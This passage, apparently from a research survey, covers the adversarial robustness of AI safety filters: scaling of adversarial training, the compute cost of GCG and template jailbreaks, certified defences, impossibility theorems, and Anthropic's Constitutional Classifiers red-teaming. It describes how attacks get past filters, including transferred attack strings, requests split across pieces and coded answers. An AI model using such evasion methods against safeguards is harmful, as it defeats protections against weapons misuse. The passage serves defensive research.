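Each of these lines is for a model of fixed size. Howe and colleagues found that the lines for larger models lay higher and further to the left, which means that an attack needed more compute for a given amount of adversarial training. A defender who keeps moving to larger models might therefore gain on the attacker, even though the attacker has the advantage at any fixed model size. They conclude that defence could have the advantage in the long run if this trend continues.

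Gleave, one of the team, was less hopeful about defence in general. Until recently he was fairly pessimistic about stopping people on the fringes from using AI to cause the greatest possible harm, according to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

A later reanalysis, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), provides some support for the optimistic extrapolation. This single-author preprint uses data that Howe and colleagues released for eight Pythia sizes, up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method before looking at the results. The study measured how much computation, including the search for attacks, each classifier needed before GCG with 128 steps succeeded on at most 10% of inputs. A classifier also had to meet this limit at its next test and keep its accuracy on ordinary text within two percentage points of the original.

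On spam, the necessary computation grew as

$$D\propto N^{0.60}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times larger would therefore need about four times as much adversarial training. As a share of the original training computation, the cost fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The exponents for film reviews, PasswordMatch and WordLength were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, though the last was too uncertain for Canale to draw a conclusion. Stricter and looser targets on spam, 5% and 20%, gave 0.58 and 0.47.

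Combining this exponent with the attacker's compute gives a rough test of the extrapolation. On a model ten times larger, the attacker would need about ten times as much compute to run 128 steps of GCG, and would succeed no more than 10% of the time. The defender would need four times as much compute for the adversarial training, so the ratio of the defender's compute to the attacker's would fall by about 60%. By this measure, growing the model favours defence even at the top of Canale's interval, where the defender would need six times as much compute.

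There are several reasons not to rely on this result. Howe and colleagues varied the training procedure with model size so that each model would use a similar amount of compute. The smallest classifiers had 60 rounds of training, while the largest had five, with attacks that strengthened much faster from round to round. Canale thinks this difference probably inflated the compute figure for small models, which would make the true exponent higher than 0.60. For the four smallest models, which had the same number of rounds, the exponent was 0.25, but its interval ran from −0.37 to 0.87. There were also weak signs that the exponent rises with model size. If it kept rising and passed 1, the advantage would disappear.

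The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to train the larger model. Since all Pythia models were trained on the same text, training one ten times larger takes ten times as much computation, which matches the increase for the attacker. If a company counted all of that training as defence, the ratio would stay about the same. In practice, companies build large models for other reasons and can turn one into a filter with little extra computation. But they still have to run the filter on every message, and each check takes about ten times as much computation with a model ten times larger.

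The defence also depends on which attacks the defender expects. Classifiers trained only against RandomToken, a weaker attack than GCG, never brought GCG's success rate below 15%, let alone to the 10% target, even with the most extra training the researchers tried.

Attack success rates of 2% and 10% are also far too high for a high-stakes filter, because an attacker can keep trying. Unlike the scaling law for images, these fits do not include a floor that more computation cannot remove, but they do not rule one out. The experiments include too few attempts to show whether the trends continue at success rates of one in a million.

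### What an attack costs in computing power

The defender's advantage from model size depends on attackers having to use methods that need a lot of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on chatbots by measuring how much computation different attacks needed to get harmful answers to half of a set of 200 requests. The three attacks were GCG, repeated rewriting of the request by a second language model, and a set of ready-made templates. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Computation is given in teraFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations.

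| Qwen2.5 chatbot | GCG | Rewriting by another model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| 7 billion | 400 | 39 | 23 |

From the smallest chatbot to the largest, the cost of GCG rose 20-fold, while the cost of the templates rose only 2.8-fold. After ten attempts, templates still worked on 94% of requests to the largest chatbot, down from 99% for the smallest. An attacker can use templates instead of GCG, so the steep rise in GCG's cost offers little protection. Part of the difference comes from how Ehghaghi and colleagues count costs. They include the cost of running the judge and the rewriting model, which stayed the same size throughout, so these parts could not rise with the size of the chatbot.

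Even the 20-fold increase is a limited obstacle, because the attack took little compute at every chatbot size. Ten steps of GCG on all 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics card, depending on the chatbot's size, or about one to three minutes per request.

Attackers may not have to run their search on the target, either. Ehghaghi and colleagues prepared attack strings on the chatbot with half a billion parameters and tried them on a newer one with 8 billion. The strings worked on 15% of requests. The success rate soon levelled off as the search on the small model continued, and it never came near 50%. An attacker who needs only one answer may be satisfied with 15%. This also weakens the argument from model size, because the search takes only the compute needed for the small model, however large the target is.

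Safety training increased the computation needed for some attacks and reduced it for others. When a 4-billion-parameter chatbot was given extra training on adversarial requests in natural language, the computation needed rose from 31 to 45 teraFLOPs for the rewriting attack and from 21 to 25 for the template attack. But GCG, which failed to reach 50% success on the ordinary version within ten steps, reached it on the trained version with 189 teraFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, since GCG's strings look nothing like natural language. The computation needed for a successful template attack on the trained version also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm. For some kinds, including chemical and biological weapons, the attacker got more success per unit of computation than on the ordinary version, so an average improvement can hide weaker protection against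 the most serious harms.

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers have, rather than aim for perfect robustness. This is reasonable for most systems, but for a high-stakes filter it works only if the defender knows what resources the most determined attacker has. Computing power is an incomplete measure of those resources because it leaves out the attacker's skill and time, so tests of deployed safeguards often count hours of expert work instead. The study did not include adaptive attacks, so attacks may take less computing power than it found.

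### Training on changes inside the model

All of Howe and colleagues' slopes depend on how much compute it takes to find attacks for the classifier to train on. An attack on an image can follow the gradient by making a pixel slightly brighter. An attack on text has to replace one whole token with another, so it can't move slightly from "cat" in the direction that most increases the loss. GCG uses the gradient to suggest replacements, then runs the classifier on 128 of them at every step to find the best.

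A language model does not work on the tokens themselves, though. It first turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers, and its later layers turn these into further lists. Developers can change these numbers by any amount. The defender's problem becomes

$$\min_w\;\text{average}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(w,\;e(x)+\delta,\;y)$$

where $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the text $x$, and $\delta$ is a change no larger than $\varepsilon$. This has the same form as Mądry and colleagues' formula for images, and the same method works. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that developers can usually find $\delta$ quickly with PGD, whereas searching for actual jailbreaks is costly.

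Latent adversarial training makes the adversarial changes to the model's internal representations. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applied this to models of up to 7 billion parameters, including classifiers, and tested them on attacks that the training had not covered. The hope is that one such change can stand in for many different texts that would cause the same mistake. The developer would then not have to think of those texts, such as the ones about exploding eyes that Redwood's contractors failed to think of.

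Some evidence suggests that the protection carries over to real text. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), Xhonneux and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on changed embeddings considerably improves robustness to text attacks and is orders of magnitude more efficient than searching for them. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes theoretical and practical results by Fu and colleagues, in which training on added strings of one length protected models against strings whose length grew with the square of the training length. Doubling the training length, for perhaps twice the compute, would therefore force the attacker to use strings roughly four times as long. But finding a string four times as long doesn't necessarily take four times the compute, and the results don't cover strings added in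 a different place.

*SecPO* (2026) provides contrary evidence from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model reads. The researchers tried six ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model on changed embeddings. Injections then succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% for a model trained on a fixed set of text attacks. The researchers used text for their remaining experiments, noting that real attackers supply text, not arbitrary embeddings. Many changes to the embeddings match no possible text, so some of the training may go towards resisting attacks that the model will never face. The result covers only one model and one kind of attack, but it shows that a search that takes less compute does not guarantee a better defence.

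Howe and colleagues thought that latent methods might change the slopes in the defender's favour. A search that used less compute would not be enough to do that. If it made adversarial training 100 times as efficient and $s$ stayed at 0.5, the same training compute would make attacks require ten times as much compute. The defender would get this large gain only once. Each further increase in the defender's compute would still raise the attacker's by a smaller factor, unless the new method also taught the classifier something more general from each example. Nobody appears to have measured $s$ for these methods.

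### More computation for each message

Defenders can also let a model think for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI models that reason in writing before they reply. They did no adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned more. There were important exceptions, and the team also found new attacks aimed at the reasoning. Pope had seen a similar effect when GPT-3 reasoned through Redwood's garden scene.

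Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar benefits in smaller, freely available models. But they noticed that earlier work had assumed attackers could not see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. Hiding the reasoning only partly protects a model, because attackers can sometimes extract it and can also interfere through outside tools the model uses while it reasons. A company can keep a filter's reasoning private if it runs the filter on its own servers, but not if it publishes the weights.

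Extra reasoning may also work best with adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* found that extra reasoning helped little when a model had only light adversarial training and the permitted changes to images were large. With smaller changes, less robust models benefited too. The proposed explanation is that reasoning helps when the attacked input contains parts the model can still recognise from its training. Adversarial training makes more attacked inputs recognisable, so each unit of reasoning might help the defender more after some adversarial training.

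Unlike adversarial training, extra reasoning costs the defender money on every message. If a filter checks 100 million messages a day and a thousand of them are attacks, doubling its reasoning doubles the bill for all 100 million. The defender could save money by sending only suspicious messages to the slower model, but the messages it most needs to catch are those that a fast classifier confidently scores as harmless, and these would never reach the slower model, which might have recognised them.

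## What has been proved about robust classifiers and filters

Howe and colleagues could measure how often three attacks fooled their classifiers, but not what a better attack would have done. Every experiment on robustness has this limit. A proof can rule out all attacks of a given kind, including ones nobody has thought of. It can also show that a defence must require a lot of resources or can't exist. But each proof depends on assumptions about the attacker, the data or the model, and those assumptions may not hold for a filter for free text.

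### Guarantees against small changes

Randomised smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one with a guarantee. The operator makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and goes with the most common label. A small change by an attacker hardly affects the vote because the noise drowns it out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how large a change the vote is certain to withstand:

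$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

- $R$ is the certified radius. No change smaller than $R$ can alter the result of the vote. To get the size of a change, square the change to each colour value (on a scale of 0 to 1), add up the squares and take the square root.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise.
- $p_A$ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and $p_B$ is the probability for the runner-up.
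- $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.99 into 2.33 and 0.01 into −2.33.

If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "cat" and 1% "dog", the radius is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. An attacker who changes the image moves the whole cloud. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that does worst on the moved cloud, among all those that label 99% of the original cloud "cat". This worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement and labels everything beyond it "dog". Even for this classifier, a change of size 1 only lowers the share of "cat" from 99% to 63%, and the share doesn't reach 50% until the change is 1.16. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so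 it works for a network of any size.

In practice, the operator has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of issuing a wrong certificate. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, about seven in 100,000 of all possible copies might still get a different one, which limits the radius to 3.8 times $\sigma$. Sampling limited Redwood's test of rare misses in the same way.

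| Radius | ImageNet photographs labelled correctly, with a certificate at this radius | Unaltered photographs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 12% | 44% |

A change of size 1 could move a single colour value across its whole range, or 1,000 values by 8 levels out of 255 each. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 colour values. The radius would have to be about 12 to cover an attacker who can change all of them by 8 levels, the usual limit on CIFAR-10. With 100,000 samples, that would require noise with a standard deviation more than three times the full range of a colour value, which would obscure most of the picture.

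A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. If a filter misses a forbidden picture that has a certificate, it will also miss all pictures very similar to it. The guarantee doesn't depend on adversarial training, since Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with random noise.

### Certificates for text

For text, researchers delete, hide or replace words at random instead of adding noise, and they measure the size of an attack by the number of words or characters it changes.

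The simplest guarantee for a text filter comes from erase-and-check, the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), which handles attacks that add tokens to a harmful prompt. It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. For attacks that add up to 20 tokens at the end, it deletes the last 20 tokens one at a time, which produces 20 shortened versions. One of these must be the original harmful prompt, so if the filter flags the original, the method blocks the attack.

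This guarantee has a one-line proof, but it can require many checks. If the added tokens could be anywhere, a 100-token prompt with up to three additions would need over 166,000 checks. Each extra check also increases the chance of blocking a harmless prompt. If every check had an independent 1% false positive rate, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports both long running times and falling accuracy on safe prompts.

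Smoothing can handle replaced words too. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the condition is the same as for images: the probability of the correct class must provably stay at 0.5 or more for every text within the permitted distance. A rough calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a filter makes many copies of a message, hides each word with a probability of 90%, and blocks the message if it flags most of the copies. An attacker replaces $d$ words. In a copy where all of those words happen to be hidden, the attack makes no difference, and this happens with probability $0.9^d$. The attack can therefore change the filter's verdict on at most

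$$1-0.9^d$$

of the copies. For three words that is 27%, so a filter that flagged more than 77% of the original copies will still block the message. For seven words it is 52%, and there is no guarantee even if the filter flagged every copy. Hiding 99% of words would raise the limit from six words to 68, but only about two words of a 200-word message would remain visible. The operator could also block any message with more than 10% of its copies flagged. At 90% hiding, this raises the limit to 21 words, at the cost of blocking harmless messages that look suspicious in one fragment out of ten.

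Recent papers try to extend this approach. For synonym substitution, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, discard noisy copies whose meaning has drifted from the original, and report larger certified limits than earlier methods with less computation. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the rate at which it deletes text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) randomly removes parts of the user's query but leaves the operator's instructions intact, assuming that the attack is confined to the query. For models that read images as well as text, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, first classify the model's answers as harmful or harmless, so that the vote can be taken over these labels. They find that a hundredth to a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough with little loss, provided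 that the classifier has a bounded error rate. The newest work, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026), addresses conversations with several turns.

Some certificates also assume something about the attack. SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, alters random characters in each, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If each altered copy has a probability $\alpha$ of failing to jailbreak the model, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

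$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, the defence holds 99.4% of the time. With $\alpha=0.4$, it holds only 37% of the time, slightly worse than a single altered copy. The certificate assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing a small probability that the attack still works. That is reasonable for a string of gibberish, which may well break after a few typos. But a jailbreak in ordinary prose is still readable with a few typos, so the certificate guarantees very little against it.

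Each of these guarantees covers only texts a short distance from a particular text, but someone seeking forbidden instructions can use any wording. The number of words changed is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since two paraphrases may share hardly any words and adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. To eliminate misses this way, a developer would need the neighbourhoods of certified texts to cover every possible forbidden text. If each neighbourhood allows only a few word changes, together they will cover almost none.

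### The data that robust learning needs

Adversarial training may not make up for the limited reach of guarantees. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. It resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images. The network could evidently fit a robust rule to the images it had seen, so it may not have seen enough of them.

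They studied the question in an artificial problem simple enough to solve. Each item belongs to class $y$, which is +1 or −1, and consists of $d$ noisy measurements:

$$x=y\theta+\sigma z$$

Here $\theta$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers that the learner doesn't know, $z$ is random noise drawn from a bell curve, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Suppose every number in $\theta$ is 1 or −1, each item has 10,000 measurements, and $\sigma=6$. No single measurement reveals much about an item's class, but together they do. A learner can use one labelled item as a template and check whether new items agree with it on balance. This method misclassifies about 0.3% of new items.

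Now let an attacker shift each measurement by up to 0.25, a tiny amount compared with the noise. The attacker shifts every measurement against the template, and 10,000 tiny effects add up. The error rate rises to about 72%. The template is vulnerable because it consists mostly of one item's noise, which gives the attacker something to push against that says nothing about the class. Averaging several labelled items makes a cleaner template. Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow with the fourth root of $d$, so that one item is always enough for ordinary accuracy. Under attack, the number of items grows:

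| Measurements per item | $\sigma$ | Labelled items for 1% error without an attack | Labelled items for 1% error with shifts of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 million | 19 | 1 | 23 |
| 100 million | 60 | 1 | about 170 |

For large $d$, the last column grows roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest shift allowed. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method can do much better than averaging. If a learner has fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ items, ignoring a constant factor, an attacker can make it wrong about half the time.

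In the proof, the attacker has the same training items as the learner and uses them to compute the best available estimate of $\theta$. When there are few items, every number in that estimate is within the permitted shift, so the attacker can subtract the estimate from items in the first class and add it to items in the second. Judging from the training data alone, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can do better than guess. The attacker doesn't need to know which classifier it faces.

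The result depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied items whose measurements are all exactly 1 or −1. A classifier that rounds each measurement to the nearer of the two undoes any shift smaller than 1, and a single labelled item is again enough. They think this helps explain why classifiers became robust much sooner on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, than on colour photographs. Text also consists of discrete symbols, but rounding doesn't help because an attacker replaces whole words.

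In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that, in the same artificial problem, a robust classifier can be trained with no more true labels than ordinary learning needs, given enough unlabelled examples. They trained a first classifier on just enough labelled items for fair ordinary accuracy, used it to label a large unlabelled set, and trained a second classifier on those guesses. Many of the guesses are wrong, but the correct ones outweigh them when averaged. Their proof requires 72 times as many examples in total as their bound for fully labelled data, but this ratio does not change with the number of measurements.

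Unlabelled data also helped with photographs. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images to the training of a CIFAR-10 network raised the share of attacked images it classified correctly from 55.4% to 62.5%, though the later AutoAttack test reduced the higher figure to 59.5%. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reached a similar conclusion in theory.

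This removes the need for extra labels but not for extra data, and the unlabelled examples have to be relevant. In Carmon and colleagues' model, if only a tenth of them are relevant, the learner needs ten times as many relevant examples, and so a hundred times as many examples in total. That is discouraging for a filter against weapons instructions, because companies have plenty of unlabelled messages but very few will contain such instructions. Language models might supply more examples, as image generators did for CIFAR-10, if the text they write resembles what attackers write.

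### Filters with less computing power than the model

More data can't help if the filter lacks the computing power to recognise what a message will do. Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, which keeps delays and costs down. Llama Guard 4, a filter from Meta, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there is a language model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The theorem lets the developer query the model while training the filter, but assumes that the filter can't see the model's weights. It applies no matter how much adversarial training the filter has had.

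The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that take little time to set but a known, much longer time to solve, however many processors work on them. Cryptographers have good candidates but haven't proved that such puzzles exist. The argument is that the request in a prompt may depend on the solution to a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. A fast filter that could still pick out the harmful prompts would in effect have solved the puzzle faster than the assumption allows.

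Ball and colleagues also prove a result about filters that read the model's answers. This one holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but it concerns harm that is very hard to recognise, such as a business plan whose consequences appear only much later. They point out that if harm is easy to recognise in an answer, a filter for it is trivial to build.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) used a different argument to show that no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless. Language models can write code, and by Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given kind of behaviour. For instance, a program might do something harmful only after a long calculation finishes, and there is no general way to tell whether a calculation will ever finish.

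Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory and handle inputs of limited length. The theorem also allows for a filter that catches every harmful program, as long as it blocks some harmless ones. The practical difficulty of detecting malware is better evidence that it is hard to judge whether a program is harmful.

Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answers in any reversible form a user specifies, that the filter has no access to the user's choice of form, and that a forbidden text still counts as forbidden after it is rewritten. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a rewritten forbidden text, so a filter based on meaning must either block everything or allow everything. They add that people may be able to assemble something forbidden out of answers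 that are each acceptable, which no filter that checks answers one at a time can prevent.

### How far the impossibility results apply

These theorems cover the worst case, which may never arise. Ball and colleagues show that some model defeats every fast filter, but they concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. In the version published as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an external filter has to work whatever the model's internals, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator who wants one filter for every model. But a company needs a filter only for its own model, which it has trained and can test, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a filter.

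Ball and colleagues also argue that weaknesses in cryptography that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people regarded as a theoretical curiosity until somebody used it in 2016 to steal over $60 million. The warning is fair, but one example doesn't show how often such curiosities become dangerous. None of the theorems estimates how long a person would need to find a working attack on a particular filter, so they can't settle whether adversarial training makes misses too hard for most attackers to find.

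A company can also let the filter read the model's answer as well as the prompt, so that it no longer has to predict what the model will do. Weapons instructions are useful only if the recipient can understand them, and an expert could usually recognise them, so Ball and colleagues' theorem about answers matters little here. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem matters more, because a disguised answer could get past a filter that would recognise it in plain language. The company can block answers that the filter can't read, but it would then also refuse some legitimate requests for code or encrypted text. Glukhov and colleagues mention an extreme version, in which the model may give only answers that somebody has approved in advance. That would work, but it would leave little reason to use a language model. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by limiting access and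 monitoring users.

The filter could also read the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a prompt, as some of Anthropic's filters do. A small filter may then be able to use the results of the model's large computation without repeating it. Ball and colleagues' theorem about prompts doesn't cover such a filter, because it assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. They conclude that safety requires this access. But nobody has proved that such filters catch everything, and an attacker may be able to find prompts that produce harmless-looking activations along with a harmful answer.

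## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses filters called Constitutional Classifiers to stop its Claude language models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described one that uses less compute and also uses Claude's activations. Neither system comes with a proof of reliability. The evidence comes mostly from red-teaming, in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the filters and counted how often they got through.

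### A written list turned into training data

The constitution lists in plain English what the filter should block and allow. In the published example, which covers chemical weapons, the forbidden items include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed items include common medicines, household products and school chemistry. Phishing scams and insider trading are also allowed, because this filter was meant to block only material related to chemical weapons.

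The developers turned the list into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests on all the listed subjects, forbidden and allowed, and then answers them.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in several ways at once.
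4. The developers train two language models on the results, along with harmless conversations supplied by contractors.

One of these models, the input classifier, reads the user's prompt. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with Claude, whatever the code is for, because a coded answer might get past the other model. That one, the output classifier, reads only Claude's answer. It produces a new score after every token, so the system can cut an answer off partway through. Once that happens, the user doesn't see the rest, even if it would have been harmless. Towards the end of training, the developers therefore used the highest score so far:

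$$p_t=\max_{s\le t}\;\sigma(z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ is the raw score after token $s$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. In 117 of 10,000 test attacks, the classifier cut off the output only after the harmful information was already out.

The classifiers caught far fewer attacks when the developers left out the harmless training examples based on the allowed list. Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because one that has seen few of them gives high scores to ordinary chemistry. The operator then has to raise the threshold to keep false positives tolerable, and more attacks score below it.

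### How far this is adversarial training

Anthropic made most of the attacks in its training data by applying known jailbreak styles to synthetic requests, before there was a classifier to attack. In adversarial training, the attacks would have targeted the current version of the classifier.

One part of the process did resemble the usual adversarial training loop. A language model wrote long attacks on a target system, and the developers added the successful ones to the training data, along with a similar number of harmless questions. These additions made up less than 2% of the examples. Sharma and colleagues found that they helped the prototype, but left them out of the improved version because the harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the data noisy. Many of the attacks had also bypassed the target's defences without obtaining an answer to the forbidden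 question, and training on those made the classifier worse. Redwood had a similar problem with paraphrases that no longer contained an injury.

In a slower loop, people attacked one version, and the developers identified the kind of weakness exposed, then revised the constitution, added new augmentations or changed the design for the next version. By the second system, the training data apparently also included some real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes only on conversations from red-teamers whose work had never been used in training, which implies that other red-teamers' work had.

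The team had first tried training the chatbot itself on successful attacks, which is closer to plain adversarial training. What the chatbot learned from attacks in ordinary text did not reliably carry over to attacks involving code, and this was one reason the team switched to separate classifiers. KataGo similarly learned to beat one version of a trap and then lost to the next. Anthropic instead tries to cover the whole forbidden subject from the start, hoping that each addition to the constitution removes a family of failures. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this approach, as their classifiers caught more attacks when they had more training data, more kinds of augmentation or a larger underlying model.

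### Two months of paid attacks

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a bug bounty company. It chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 of them actively participated. Each participant received ten forbidden questions and tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get Claude to answer all of them. The maximum reward was $15,000. The researchers estimated from usage logs and participants' reports that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually gives the figure as "over 3,000".

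Language models graded the jailbroken answers. They listed the main points that an unguarded model's answers tended to contain, then counted how many of these appeared in each jailbroken answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then submit improved versions.

| Outcome on ten questions | Result |
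|---|---|
| Jailbreak reports submitted | 113 |
| Reports that answered all ten in at least half the detail | 0 |
| Reports that answered more than six in at least half the detail | 9 |
| Most questions answered in full detail in one report | 5 |
| Most questions answered in full detail by one person, across all reports | 6 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but partial ones were common. Even the most resistant question was answered in four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. Anthropic paid out $95,000.

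Sharma and colleagues think many passing answers were of little use. Attackers had often replaced the forbidden question with a vaguer, harmless one, and the long technical answer happened to contain enough of the listed points. The researchers concluded that attackers had mainly exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. If so, the partial successes were less serious than they look. But it also means that attackers spent some of those hours trying to satisfy the grader, and someone who really wanted the information might have used that time differently. Redwood's contractors, who were rewarded for low scores, had likewise produced thousands of examples with borderline injuries.

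One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a software error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had correctly flagged an answer.

The prototype was also too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. As with Redwood's filter, this makes it hard to tell how much of the robustness came from the training and how much from a threshold that blocked nearly everything doubtful.

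The researchers compared the parts of the system on a sample of prompts from the bounty. An unguarded model gave harmful answers to these prompts about 16% of the time. The rate was probably this low because many attackers had altered the questions so much that they were no longer harmful. Claude's ordinary safety training lowered the rate only to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

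### A usable version meets the public

For the improved version, the developers used smaller models as classifiers, greatly expanded the allowed list and reset the thresholds. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic attacks succeeded against Claude alone, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance.

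The false positives mostly affected people asking about chemistry. Among harmless chemistry questions from real users, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered. They blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so smaller ones seem to make some of them because they lack the knowledge to recognize that advanced chemistry questions are harmless.

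The 4.4% figure is for a fixed collection of attacks. Some were of kinds left out of the training data, and some were designed to evade classifiers, but nobody had adapted them to this version. To test it against adapted attacks, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a demonstration answer eight questions about chemical weapons from 3 to 10 February 2025.

Nearly 14,000 people tried Anthropic's jailbreak challenge. Anthropic estimates that the 339 who got past at least one question spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. The team had a universal jailbreak. Another participant's method was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and had to be given part of the answer to the last one. According to HackerOne's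 *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while somebody trying to build a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, though in normal operation it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and retrain on what it finds. But participants had only a week, with no prize money until the third day, while a real attacker could take months and pass a working method on to others. Anthropic calculates that correcting the automatic grader's mistakes would have changed only 0.26% of its decisions.

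The version that used little enough compute and refused few enough requests to deploy therefore still had failures that a determined group could find within days. It did make them hard to find, since thousands of hours of work by experienced attackers produced only one clear universal jailbreak.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing showed that using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer was itself a weakness, because neither classifier could see both. Some attackers spread a request across material that looked harmless piece by piece. Others got Claude to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt.

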